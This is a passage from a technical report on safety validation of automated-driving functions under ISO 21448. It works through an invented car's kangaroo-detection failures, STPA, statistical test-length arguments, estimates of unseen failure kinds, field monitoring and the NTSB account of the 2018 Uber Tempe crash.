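ISO 21448 borrows severity and controllability from ISO 26262, but uses them only to decide which hazardous events need further work, not to assign an ASIL. If an event can injure someone and is not controllable in general, the company must set an acceptance criterion for the remaining risk and look for causes. If either rating is zero, the company documents the evidence for that rating. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes the same two conditions.

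Sources differ on whether this evaluation includes exposure. According to Putze and colleagues, the 2022 standard leaves it out. Czarnecki and Kuwajima list it among the ratings that engineers assign at this stage. *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues, 2023) includes a column for it in its analysis sheet but assigns no ASIL. The difference has little practical effect, because even Czarnecki and Kuwajima base the decision to investigate only on severity and controllability. Engineers may record exposure, but they cannot skip analysing an event because its exposure rating is low. Exposure can matter later, when the company works out how much testing it needs.

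This helps with rare animals. Treating animals as a separate situation with exposure E2 lowered the invented car's rating from ASIL D to B under ISO 26262. ISO 21448 requires the company to investigate collisions with large animals however rare they are, so the company gains nothing at this stage by dividing driving into narrower situations.

The disadvantage is that the filter does not distinguish a minor injury from a death. Putze and colleagues consider this a possible regression from the ASIL scheme and criticise ISO for giving no reason for it. They also point out that, strictly speaking, no hazard could be rated S0, because S0 means no harm and a hazard is by definition a potential source of harm. The lack of grades is probably the bigger problem in practice. Becker and colleagues identified 81 potential triggering events for two manoeuvres, and a yes-or-no filter does not help a company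 decide which to address first.

### Four ways to hit the same animal

The invented car could hit a kangaroo for any of the following reasons.

| What goes wrong | Functional insufficiency | Triggering condition | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The specification omits kangaroos | Insufficiency of specification at the vehicle level | A kangaroo in the car's path | Use wildlife records for the ODD to complete the list, then retrain the detector |
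| The specification includes kangaroos, but the detector misses one | Performance insufficiency of the detector | For example, a crouching kangaroo in patchy shade | Train on such pictures, and add a lidar |
| The detector finds the kangaroo, but the distance is wrong | Performance insufficiency of the distance measurement | The kangaroo's feet leave the road | Measure the distance by radar or lidar |
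| The position is right, but the planner predicts the motion badly | Insufficiency of specification if the engineers specified the wrong motion, otherwise a performance insufficiency | A kangaroo beside the road jumps into the lane | Slow down near animals beside the road |

The omission is the easiest to correct once someone notices it. Missed detections are harder to correct because retraining makes them rarer but, as Werling and colleagues noted, never eliminates them.

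Training the detector on more pictures of kangaroos would do little to reduce the distance error, because it already recognises the animal. Adding a radar may not be enough either, since Volvo's test system had one and still got the distance wrong. The engineers also need to specify which measurement the system should use when two differ.

A car with perfect sensors can still crash if it predicts movement badly. Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h and is 20 metres away when a kangaroo standing 4 metres from its path jumps towards the path at 8 m/s. The kangaroo is in the path half a second later. Even if the car brakes at 6 m/s² from the moment of the jump, it covers the 20 metres in about three-quarters of a second and is still travelling at about 83 km/h. If it had already slowed to 50 km/h, it could stop in 16 metres, which would leave about 0.3 seconds to react.

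Prediction is also harder to check. Engineers can compare a distance estimate with the true distance, but Czarnecki and Kuwajima point out that a prediction has no equivalent ground truth. They count it as an error if the planner leaves out a likely future. If a kangaroo stays where it is, for example, the planner may still have been wrong to rule out a jump.

One harm can therefore have several causes. Putze and colleagues give the example of ice on a lorry's roof. The car behind may follow too closely because its sensors cannot observe the ice well, or swerve dangerously when the ice falls because the engineers specified a poor evasive manoeuvre. Either error can injure the passengers, so a company has to include both when it compares the risk with its acceptance criterion.

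### Modify, restrict or hand over

Most of the countermeasures in the table modify the system, but a company can also restrict the function. Suppose tests show that the detector finds kangaroos reliably only within 50 metres, and the car takes 0.4 seconds to react. At 80 km/h the car travels 9 metres before braking and 41 metres while braking, so it can stop just in time. Limiting the car to 80 km/h would deal with these late detections without changing the detector, though it would not help with a kangaroo that the detector never finds.

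A restriction is useful only if the car can detect when it applies. The company could use a map to keep the car on fenced motorways, but it could not enforce a rule against driving where there are kangaroos, because the car's detector misses them.

Handing control to the driver takes too long when an animal is already in the lane. Becker and colleagues cite an estimate of 10 to 15 seconds for a driver to take over from a Level 3 system, while a car at 100 km/h reaches a kangaroo 90 metres ahead in 3.2 seconds. A handover is better suited to conditions the car can anticipate, such as the end of a fenced section. At Level 4, the car has to bring itself to a minimal risk condition. ISO 21448 allows this fallback after the car detects either a functional insufficiency or a failure, but a car that confidently classifies the kangaroo as scrub has detected neither, so the fallback would not start.

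### Searching through a list of conditions

The simplest way to look for functional insufficiencies is to go through a list of conditions and ask how each would affect the function. Expósito Jiménez and colleagues did this for the emergency brake of a small driverless robot with four lidars. They divided the function into sensing, perception algorithms, decision and actuation, and worked through their list with developers and other experts. They found, for example, that heavy snow could shorten the lidars' range, and that fog could look like an obstacle and make the robot brake.

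Heavy rain affected the actuation instead. The robot starts an emergency stop when an obstacle comes within a calculated distance:

*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² / 2*b*

Here *v* is the speed, *ρ* the response time, *a* the maximum acceleration during that time and *b* the braking rate. With the robot's values of 50 km/h, 1 second, 2 m/s² and 5 m/s², the distance is about 40 metres. If rain reduced the braking rate to 3 m/s², the robot would need 46 metres to stop even without accelerating first, and would hit the obstacle at about 21 km/h. The proposed remedy is to detect rain and adjust the calculation.

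In this first analysis, the researchers added only one condition at a time. This makes causes easy to trace, but it can miss dangerous combinations of conditions. Their ODD also contained only stationary objects, so the analysis did not cover moving animals.

### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method introduced by the engineer Nancy Leveson, starts from the commands that control a system. *Applying systems-theoretic process analysis in the context of cooperative driving* (2019) explains that this is because the way components interact can make a system unsafe even when each component works as intended. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2021), the draft of ISO 21448, devotes a section of an annex to STPA. *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024) uses the method specifically to find triggering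 conditions.

For the invented car, the engineers would first write down the loss they want to prevent, which is a collision that injures someone. They would also write down a hazard that could lead to it, such as the car being too close to an obstacle to stop. They would then draw the control loop, in which the driving computer sends commands to the brakes, the brakes change the car's speed, and the camera sends information about the road back to the computer.

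Next, they would consider how the braking command could be unsafe:

- The computer does not brake although a kangaroo is in the lane.
- It brakes hard for a shadow when a lorry is close behind.
- It brakes too late, after the kangaroo has landed.
- It stops braking too soon, because a hop makes the kangaroo appear further away.

None of these requires a broken part. The HARA under ISO 26262 also considered a missing braking command, but the engineers attributed it to failures. In STPA, they ask what information could lead a working computer to issue the wrong command. The model may have no class for kangaroos, or the software may assume that an animal's feet are on the road. If the engineers also find that the camera could freeze, they can pass that cause to the team working on ISO 26262.

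The last step is to turn each unsafe command into a constraint, for example that the computer must keep braking while a solid object is in the lane. *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017) identified 27 unsafe control actions for a fully automated vehicle. One was failing to provide a valid trajectory on a highway, which could be caused by wrong information from a remote server after a loss of communication.

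Becker and colleagues combined STPA with a review of known sensor and algorithm limits. They found 59 potential triggering events related to system limitations and 22 related to misuse, and suggested 126 countermeasures. In one case, the lane markings are missing, so the car follows the vehicle in front, which is swerving. The system could check that vehicle's path against nearby landmarks before following it.

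*A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes further uses of STPA, for lane keeping and for driving systems with neural networks. STPA helps engineers ask better questions, but they still need to know enough about the road to answer them.

### Errors over time: STEAM and MoSAFE

STPA can identify a missed detection as a cause, but it cannot determine how long the detector can miss an object before the car crashes. Czarnecki and Kuwajima address this with two linked tools. Their SOTIF Temporal Error and Failure Model (STEAM) extends ISO's cause-and-effect model from single errors to sequences of errors. Model-based SOTIF Analysis of Failures and Errors (MoSAFE) then works backwards from dangerous behaviour by the car to the error sequences that could produce it.

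In their example, a car at 54 km/h approaches a stationary vehicle 117.5 metres ahead. It plans to brake gently, at 1 m/s², and stop 5 metres short, but it can brake at up to 8 m/s² if necessary. The researchers interrupt the braking in a mathematical model and calculate the worst collision that each total length of interruption could cause.

| Total interruption | Highest impact speed | Severity at worst |
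|---|---|---|
| Less than 1.97 s | No collision | None |
| 1.97 to 2.29 s | 19 km/h | S0 |
| 2.29 to 2.76 s | 28 km/h | S1 |
| 2.76 to 3.57 s | 37 km/h | S2 |
| More than 3.57 s | 54 km/h | S3 |

The timing of an interruption matters as much as its length. In this model, a two-second interruption at the start does no harm because the car can brake harder afterwards. The shortest interruption that causes a collision comes near the end, when the car has slowed to about 9 km/h and is 8 metres from the other vehicle.

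Engineers then trace the interruption back through the software. The planner stops braking when the tracker, which follows objects from one picture to the next, loses the vehicle. The tracker can bridge short gaps in detection and, in this model, never creates new ones. At ten pictures a second, the approach takes at most 150 pictures. If the detector misses the vehicle in fewer than 19 of them, missed detections cannot cause a collision. Engineers cannot trace the error back through the detector's neural network in the same way, so they test the detector under different conditions and estimate how often it misses the vehicle in 19 or more pictures.

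The invented car has less room for error. It takes 25 pictures a second and must start braking within 0.9 seconds, so it has about 23 pictures in which to detect the kangaroo. If the detector missed the kangaroo in half of all pictures at random, the chance of 23 misses in a row would be 0.5²³, or about 1 in 8 million. But the pictures are nearly identical, so if the detector classifies this kangaroo as scrub in one, it will probably do so in all 23. The miss rate per picture is therefore a poor measure of safety, and an assessor should ask how often the detector misses an object for long enough to cause a crash.

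The worked example assumes perfect measurements of distance and speed and ignores reaction time, so its limit of 19 pictures would not hold for a hopping kangaroo whose distance is mismeasured. The method also needs a starting scenario and test data that represent it, so an analysis of stationary vehicles cannot reveal a problem with animals.

### Comparison with fault-based analysis

A fair comparison would give the same design to two teams, one looking for faults and one for functional insufficiencies, and count what each found. The work of Becker and colleagues comes close to this comparison, but only for hazards. Two of their four hazards, leaving the lane and interfering with a more important safety system, also appeared in the 2018 study of lane centring under ISO 26262. The other two concerned lane changes, which the 2018 study did not cover. That study included one further hazard,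 an unexpected loss of lane centring, which Becker and colleagues excluded because it results from a failure.

The interviewed experts agreed that both kinds of analysis could use the same list of hazards. The analyses differ mainly in the causes, but the comparison does not show how many causes only one approach would have found. The 2018 study had also used STPA, so the comparison cannot show what STPA adds. *Applying systems-theoretic process analysis in the context of cooperative driving* mentions a study of a four-wheel-drive system in which STPA was much faster than the alternatives, but its speed does not show whether it finds more causes.

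### Conditions that nobody lists

To help analysts think of triggering conditions, Becker and colleagues compiled a list of 210 variables, many of them from a US database of fatal crashes. They describe the list as an incomplete aid to brainstorming. Even if each variable were either present or absent, there would be 21,945 possible pairs and about 1.5 million combinations of three. No team can discuss them all, so analysts choose the ones that seem plausible.

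An item can also be lost between steps of the analysis. Becker and colleagues started from crash types that included hitting a pedestrian or an animal, but the forward impacts in their tables of hazardous events involve only pedestrians and stationary objects. Omitting animals matters little for lane keeping, but the same simplification for a braking function could leave kangaroos out of the analysis.

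A new region makes the problem worse because the analysts' experience comes from elsewhere. A Swedish team could apply STPA carefully, ask why the computer might not brake for an animal, and list fog, snow and a moose half hidden by trees. It would have little reason to list an animal that hops. Motorists' associations, insurers and road crews in New South Wales could point out kangaroos immediately, but someone has to ask them, and they may not know that hopping affects camera-based perception.

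Test scenarios derived from recorded driving depend less on what analysts can imagine. *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles* uses this method in an approval procedure it proposes for Singapore. Developers would keep uploading data after deployment, so the collection could grow to include new kinds of traffic, such as personal mobility devices. Recordings from Singapore would not include kangaroos, so a company entering Australia would have to collect new recordings there.

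## Testing for scenarios nobody has listed

A company that has finished listing and analyzing scenarios still does not know how often its cars will meet one it missed. It cannot stage a test of such a scenario, but ISO 21448 requires it to show that the risk from these unknown scenarios is acceptable. The most direct evidence is a long record of driving.

### The four scenario areas

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas by whether the company knows about them and whether they make the car behave hazardously. For the invented car, the areas might contain the following.

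| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A cow stands in the lane, and the car brakes | A moose stands in heavy shade, and tests show that the car sometimes misses it |
| **Unknown** | An emu stands in the lane, and the car happens to take it for a deer and brakes | A kangaroo stands in the lane, and the car does not brake |

*Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a literature review, describes the goal as making the set of unknown hazardous scenarios as small as possible. The company also has to reduce the set of known hazardous scenarios. When a test car first fails to brake for a kangaroo, that scenario becomes known, and successful retraining then makes it harmless. "Unknown" means unknown to the company, even if local drivers already know about kangaroos. The size of each set depends on how often its scenarios occur as well as on how many there are, so one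 common scenario can matter more than a thousand rare ones.

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) summarises how the standard handles known and unknown scenarios. Under Clause 10, engineers check the sensors, the planning software and the whole car against scenarios they have already identified. For unknown scenarios, Clause 11 recommends exploring real roads and testing a fleet over a long period.

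According to Putze and colleagues, ISO 21448 requires a low average risk and also that no known scenario could lead to an unreasonable risk for specific road users. A company that knows its car often fails to detect people in wheelchairs therefore cannot rely on a low overall crash rate. This requirement does not protect a group if the company has not discovered that its car puts them at risk.

### From an acceptance criterion to a validation target

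An acceptance criterion defines how much risk is tolerable. In one of ISO's examples, a company uses traffic statistics to set a limit of one accident per X kilometres. A validation target is a test result the company can use to argue that it has met the criterion, such as no hazardous behaviour during an endurance run of Y hours.

ISO 21448 lists several rationales for choosing the criterion, including a positive risk balance, meaning that the system prevents more harm than it causes, and reducing the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Suppose the invented company finds that, with human drivers, collisions with large animals injure someone once every 5 million hours of driving. It applies a safety factor of 2, so its criterion is one injury in 10 million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour.

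Waiting for injuries would be a slow and unethical way to test this. An annex to ISO 21448 therefore shows how to convert a tolerable rate of harm into a tolerable rate of hazardous behaviour:

tolerable rate of hazardous behaviour = tolerable rate of harm / (P(E) × P(C) × P(S))

P(E) is the probability that the hazardous behaviour occurs in a situation where it can do harm, P(C) is the probability that nobody can then prevent the harm, and P(S) is the probability that the outcome is severe enough to count. Here, the hazardous behaviour is the car keeping its speed with a large animal in its lane. If half the animals fail to jump clear, no passenger can intervene, and one collision in five injures someone, the tolerable rate is 10⁻⁷ / (0.5 × 1 × 0.2) = 10⁻⁶ per hour.

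Putze and colleagues criticise the annex for treating such probabilities as known from field data, although the probabilities can depend on the car. Human drivers often brake before they hit an animal. A car that has not detected the animal hits it at full speed, so perhaps two collisions in five would injure someone. The tolerable rate would then fall to 5 × 10⁻⁷, and the company would have to test for twice as long. Putze and colleagues also object that the calculation covers only one hazardous behaviour, although several can cause the same harm, as in their example of ice on a lorry's roof.

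### Three million hours without an event

To set the length of the test, the annex assumes that hazardous events occur independently and at a constant average rate *R*. The probability of no events in *n* hours is then exp(−*Rn*). The company looks for the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

exp(−*Rn*) = 0.05, so *R* = −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

After *n* hours without an event, 3/*n* is the 95% upper bound on the rate. To show a rate below 10⁻⁶ per hour, the company needs 3 million hours without an event, or 150 million kilometres at an average of 50 km/h. A hundred test cars driving ten hours a day would take more than eight years.

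A car with a true rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, ten times better than required, can still fail the test, because the probability of at least one event in 3 million hours is 26%. A car exactly at the limit passes only 5% of the time. The invented car is at this limit, with an assumed rate of 10⁻⁶ missed animals per hour.

After an event, the company may be tempted to keep driving. For a test that allows one event, 4.74 million hours are enough, but only if the company chose that test at the start. If it plans for 3 million hours and extends the test after a single event, a car at the limit has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%. Betschinske and colleagues warn against this. They describe sequential tests that let a company check its results as it drives, but the company must set the error limits for these tests in advance.

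The choice of statistics can also shorten the test without making the car any safer:

- ISO 21448 does not prescribe a confidence level, and its example uses 67%. At that level the formula gives 1.1 million hours. Betschinske and colleagues put the increase from 67% to 99% at a factor of 4.6, but the formula gives about 4.2, and a factor of 4.6 would correspond to a starting level of 63%.
- A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, an assumption about which rates are likely before any testing. A prior that treats all rates as equally likely gives the same 3 million hours. Another widely used one, Jeffreys' prior, puts more weight on rates near zero and gives 1.9 million. Betschinske and colleagues recommend the first unless the company can justify something else.

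#### What the calculation assumes

The 3 million hours must resemble the driving that customers will do. Someone also has to notice every event. If the car classifies a kangaroo as scrub and the kangaroo jumps clear at the last moment, the car's log won't record a near miss. It is also doubtful that the events are independent, since a drought that brings kangaroos to the roadside can cause many of them in one week.

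The car must also stay the same throughout the test. Koopman (2025) notes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion, that every software update and every change in the surroundings may invalidate earlier experience. An update that teaches the detector to recognise kangaroos might make it worse at recognising cyclists. A company that released new software every week and fully tested each version would need nearly 18,000 cars driving day and night. Companies therefore usually have to argue that some of the old mileage still counts, and they need evidence about what the update changed to support that argument.

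Another contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* agreed that these assumptions are normally wrong, but still found the calculation useful because it shows the most a record could prove under ideal conditions. Even a perfect record of 100,000 hours only supports a rate below 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. If a company claims a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour after driving that long, an assessor can conclude that the mileage is insufficient proof without settling whether the assumptions hold.

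### Ten kinds of trigger or ten thousand

Mileage can measure the total rate of hazardous events, but how quickly the company can reduce that rate depends on how many kinds of triggering condition cause those events. For example, two cars could have the same total rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, one from 10 kinds of trigger with a rate of 10⁻⁷ each and the other from 10,000 kinds with a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ each.

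In 10⁸ hours of testing, each car has about 100 hazardous events. The first car encounters each of its triggers about ten times, while the second encounters about a hundred different triggers, nearly all of them once. Suppose the engineers perfectly fix each car's response to every trigger seen in testing. A trigger with rate *r* has probability exp(−*rn*) of not appearing in *n* hours. That is exp(−10), or 0.005%, for each of the first car's triggers and exp(−0.01), or 99%, for each of the second's. The fixes therefore remove almost all of the first car's risk but only about 1% of the second's.

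The table shows how much of the original risk remains after different amounts of testing, including for a car with a mixture of common and rare triggers.

| Hours of testing | 10 kinds at 10⁻⁷ | 5 kinds at 10⁻⁷ and 5,000 at 10⁻¹⁰ | 10,000 kinds at 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁷ | 37% | 68% | 99.9% |
| 10⁸ | 0.005% | 50% | 99% |
| 10⁹ | Almost none | 45% | 90% |

The mixed car improves quickly at first, as engineers fix the common problems, and then hardly at all. Anyone who extrapolated from the first 100 million hours would overestimate the improvement over the next 900 million.

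In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Philip Koopman argued that a company may never reach acceptable safety by driving, waiting for a failure and fixing it. This would be the case if surprises on the road have a heavy-tailed distribution, in which rare cases together make up a large share of the total. The car would then have to cope with novelty and detect when it had met a surprise. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* compares severe crashes to winning a lottery. Training data drawn from ordinary tickets would probably not include the grand prize, which matters most.

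Koopman's argument is conditional because the shape of the tail depends on the design of the car as well as on the road. Kangaroos, emus and camels are three kinds of trigger for a detector that learns one species at a time, but they may not be triggers at all for a car that uses lidar to stop for any large solid object. One design change can remove thousands of rare kinds of trigger, including some that no test car has met, whereas the table assumes that engineers fix only what they have seen. The heavy tail is a strong reason to prefer such general changes to adding more animals to the detector's list.

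### Estimating what testing has not found

A company can get some idea of the tail from its own test results by counting how often events repeat. The method is the Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. Biologists use the same reasoning to estimate how likely the next animal they catch is to belong to a species they have not yet recorded. For hazardous events, it is:

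share of events due to unseen kinds ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / total number of events

In the example with 10 kinds, each kind has appeared about ten times after 100 events, and almost certainly none has appeared only once, so the estimate is zero. With 10,000 kinds, about 99 of the 100 events are the only one of their kind, so the estimate is 99%. Both estimates match the remaining risk in the table.

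To see why this works, suppose a kind makes up a share *p* of all events. The probability that it appears exactly once in *n* + 1 events is (*n* + 1) × *p* × (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Dividing by *n* + 1 leaves *p* × (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the probability that the kind is absent from the first *n* events and appears in the next one. Adding this up over all kinds gives the expected share of events that belong to kinds not seen in the first *n*. *Forking* (2026), a paper on language models, applies this identity to continuations of a text and notes that it holds for expected values, so a single count can still be too high or too low by chance.

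Suppose the invented company records 40 events. Of these, 18 involve kangaroos, 9 emus and 5 wombats, and the other 8 each have a different cause. The estimate is 8/40, so about 20% of future events would come from kinds the company has not seen. Even if it fixed every known kind perfectly, about a fifth of the original risk would remain.

The estimate depends on what counts as a kind. If the company files all 8 odd events under "other obstacles", no kind has appeared only once and the estimate drops to zero. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) suggests a stricter rule, which is to treat a failure as new if the fixes already in place would not prevent it. An assessor could apply this rule to the company's log by asking, for each group of events, which single change would prevent all of them.

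The estimate also ignores severity and needs a reasonable number of events. A company with no crashes would have to count near misses or safety-driver takeovers instead. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea from failures to operating conditions. It estimates how much of a system's use will fall in conditions with too few examples in the data, including those with none. A company could use this before any failure occurs, for instance to estimate how much of its driving will be in kinds of weather it has recorded fewer than 50 times.

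#### Deciding when to stop

A company that calculates the estimate every week and stops testing on the first good result repeats the mistake of extending a failed test. Li and colleagues developed an upper bound that remains valid whenever the developer decides to stop. It works like a series of bets that the next test will not reveal a new kind of failure. In the simplest version, a gambler bets that the probability of a new kind is below *u*. The gambler's money is multiplied by 1 + *u* after each test without a new kind and by *u* after each test with one. If it reaches 20 times the initial stake, the developer can stop and conclude with 95% confidence that the probability is below *u*.

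They tried a more refined version on 5,001 recorded sessions of AI coding agents and grouped the failures into 538 kinds. The procedure needed 3,045 sessions on average to show that the probability of a new kind of failure was below 10% per session. A variant that relied mostly on automatic labels needed only 896 true labels but had to examine 8,943 sessions.

These figures do not apply to cars, where the tolerable probability is far smaller. For *u* = 10⁻⁶ per hour, the gambler's money grows by one millionth after each hour without a new kind. Growing it twentyfold takes ln(20) / 10⁻⁶, or about 3 million hours, even if no new kind appears. Counting kinds helps a company understand the tail, but it does not remove the need for millions of hours of driving.

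### Ways to drive fewer kilometres

Betschinske and colleagues rated ten ways of reducing the test distance. They found that none was both broadly accepted and fully worked out, and that no alternative could completely replace testing on real roads. The ratings are their own judgement, and a subsidiary of the supplier Continental funded the work.

#### Testing a known trigger on its own

Testing can take far less time when the company already knows the trigger. At the assumed rate of one large animal every 20,000 hours, the invented company needs a miss probability below 2% to reach 10⁻⁶ per hour. By the same 3/*n* rule, it can show this with about 150 encounters and no misses. Those encounters would take 3 million hours on ordinary roads, but might take a few weeks in a wildlife reserve.

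The company must also provide evidence for its figure for the rate of encounters. If each of the two figures has a 5% chance of being too low, confidence in the result is only 90%. The encounters must be representative, because 150 encounters with kangaroos provide no evidence about how the system handles emus.

#### Scenario databases

A scenario database extends this approach to many situations at once. Ploeg, de Gelder and colleagues describe the procedure in *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles*. Engineers record real driving, divide it into events such as a car ahead starting to brake, and describe each scenario by a few numbers, such as speed and distance. They estimate how often each combination of values occurs and generate new test scenarios, with extra ones from the dangerous end of the range. Betschinske and colleagues describe a related method, in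 which engineers multiply each scenario's hourly frequency by how often the car fails in it and add up the results.

A database built from 30,000 hours of recording has a 95% chance of containing a given scenario type that occurs on average once every 10,000 hours, but only a 3% chance of containing one that occurs once every million hours. Engineers can change the values in recorded scenarios, for example to generate a pedestrian who walks faster than any in the data, but this does not produce types of behavior that were never recorded, such as an animal that hops.

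Even for scenario types that have been recorded, testing a few values may not be enough. A car could brake for a pedestrian walking at 4 km/h or 6 km/h, but not at 5 km/h. Betschinske and colleagues cite evidence that performance does not always change smoothly between test points, and they found no published threshold for sufficient coverage.

Kodiak, which develops self-driving trucks, already uses a similar method. It divides driving into events ranging from the mundane to the rare and compares its own estimated risk with that of human drivers, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. Kodiak says it can estimate risk with bounded uncertainty. An assessor would need to check whether those bounds account for events Kodiak has not listed.

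#### Simulation and replay

Simulation can accumulate mileage quickly, but, as with SMIRK, a simulator contains only what someone has modelled. A thousand computers, each running at ten times real speed, could complete 3 million hours of driving in less than two weeks. If the simulator's catalogue has no kangaroo, the car will not encounter one, however long the simulation runs.

Hoss and colleagues explain that sensor hardware interacts with the real world in complex ways that are hard to reproduce, so real tests of perception remain essential. For example, an artist may give a simulated kangaroo a sharper outline than a real one has against the scrub, so a car could pass the test in the simulator and still fail on the road. Betschinske and colleagues add that small inaccuracies in a model can grow as they pass through the rest of the system.

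Replaying recorded sensor data avoids having to draw objects such as the kangaroo. A company can run each new software version on all its old recordings, which partly answers Koopman's objection about updates. However, a camera with a different resolution or mounting position would have produced different pictures. Betschinske and colleagues found one 2021 press release announcing a system that converts old recordings for new sensors, but no public details of how it works. The recorded traffic also cannot react if the new software brakes where the old version did not.

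#### Importance sampling

Most hours of driving are uneventful, in simulation as well as on the road. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* gives the example of a car following another. At most distances and speeds nothing happens, so random tests may spend almost their whole budget on safe cases. Importance sampling means testing dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then correcting for this:

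weight of a result = probability in normal driving / probability in the test

If the company tests on roads where kangaroos are 100 times as common, each missed kangaroo counts as one hundredth of an event. About 30,000 hours on these roads yield the 150 encounters that would otherwise take 3 million hours.

Results from conditions the company tests less often than customers encounter them must be given more weight instead. Suppose gravel roads make up 10% of customers' driving but only 1% of the test. Each event on gravel then counts as ten, so a few chance events can badly distort the result. A hazard that occurs only on roads the company has left out never appears in the test, and no weight can correct for that. Li and colleagues draw a fixed share of their tests from normal conditions, which would help here. If a tenth of the tests are drawn from ordinary driving, no result can have a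 weight above ten.

Researchers use importance sampling widely in simulated tests of automated driving. Betschinske and colleagues found no published example of its use in tests on real roads, where it is hard to describe a whole route with a few probabilities.

#### Collected corner cases and near misses

Engineers also collect unusual scenes, known as corner cases, from crash reports, test drives and other companies' failures. Such a collection could include a kangaroo years before a company considers selling cars in Australia. Koopman expects that generalising from observed data to whole classes of unusual situations will help, but does not expect it to be enough.

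A collection of this kind does not reflect how often each scene occurs in traffic, so its pass rate is a poor measure of risk. If a car handles 990 of 1,000 collected scenes, the 10 it fails might account for 1% of the encounters on its roads or for 90%. Developers may also train on the scenes they later use as tests, and the car can then pass without having learned to handle new ones.

Engineers can also use near misses to estimate collision rates. In extreme value analysis, they measure how close the car came to a collision each time, fit a curve to the closest cases, and extend it to estimate how often the distance would reach zero. Betschinske and colleagues report that researchers obtained collision rates consistent with traffic statistics from much less driving than the 3/*n* rule requires. The estimates were very sensitive to how the researchers measured closeness. The method also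 assumes that crashes are more extreme versions of near misses, which is plausible for cars that follow too closely but less so for a kangaroo that the car never detects, because the car may have had no near misses with kangaroos.

### Monitoring after release

Some triggers will appear only after customers start using the car. Clause 13 of ISO 21448 requires the company to define a process for monitoring its cars in the field. The clause covers what to observe and how to evaluate and resolve any problems found. One purpose of the monitoring is to check whether the estimate of residual risk made at release was accurate.

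A fleet collects evidence far faster than a test programme. A hypothetical fleet of 100,000 cars completes 3 million hours once each car has driven for 30 hours, perhaps within the first month. The company can therefore find out very early if the rate of hazardous events is ten times higher than it estimated. But the passengers are then part of the test, so monitoring cannot replace the work before release.

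How much the company gains depends again on the tail. With 10 kinds of trigger at 10⁻⁷ per hour each, the fleet meets each kind about once for every 100 hours that each car drives, so engineers could fix all of them early in the fleet's life. With 10,000 kinds at 10⁻¹⁰ each, the fleet has about 1,000 hazardous events in its 10⁹ hours, of about 950 kinds. Fixing any one kind prevents very little, because most would not have occurred again. The log would still be useful if engineers looked for what the events had in common, such as the lack of a sensor that detects solid objects.

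Monitoring requires a signal that does not depend on the component that failed. Besides disagreements between the lidar and the camera, the company could record impacts, late swerves and passengers' complaints.

*Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) considers a safety argument based on near-miss reports, in which the company responds to each near miss before a similar situation causes a loss. If there are 100 near misses for every crash, the first event of a new kind has about a 99% chance of being a near miss, which would give the company a warning.

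A safety argument that relies on monitoring must also deal with edge cases that affect many cars at once. For example, a dust storm over a region might confuse 1,000 cars on the same afternoon. If there is one crash for every 100 near misses, about 10 of those cars would crash before an engineer had read the first report. A company that relies on monitoring therefore needs a way to restrict or stop its fleet within minutes, as well as a way to correct the software.

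## Classifying real failures: faults and insufficiencies on public roads

Robotaxi companies now run fleets large enough to meet triggers that their engineers never listed, and some of the results are public. Three questions help to classify an incident:

1. Did a component depart from its specification? If so, the car had a fault, which ISO 26262 covers.
2. Was the specification silent or wrong about the situation? If so, the car had an insufficiency of specification.
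3. Did the system reach a technical limit, such as a sensor's range or a classifier's accuracy? If so, it had a performance insufficiency.

More than one answer can be yes. For Volvo's trouble with kangaroos, for example, the answers are no, yes and yes. The question about faults is usually the hardest for outsiders to answer, because companies rarely publish their specifications. Outsiders have to rely on indirect evidence, such as the car's diagnostics, the dates of software releases, the remedy the company chose, and whether the problem came back.

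### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a dry, lit road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's experimental ADS, and a human operator sat behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published the fullest account, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which reconstructs the last seconds before the impact from the car's data.

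| Time before impact | How the system classified the pedestrian | Path it predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | "Other" (an unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Alternately vehicle and "other" | Alternately along the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
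| 1.5 s | "Other" | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in good time, but the software wrongly predicted her path as she walked across the road. It discarded an object's tracking history whenever the object's classification changed, and without a history it usually treated the object as stationary. When a classification lasted long enough for a new history to build up, the software predicted that an object classified as a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane.

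According to the NTSB, "the system design did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict that they would cross if it kept classifying them as pedestrians and measured their movement, but it never classified this woman as a pedestrian.

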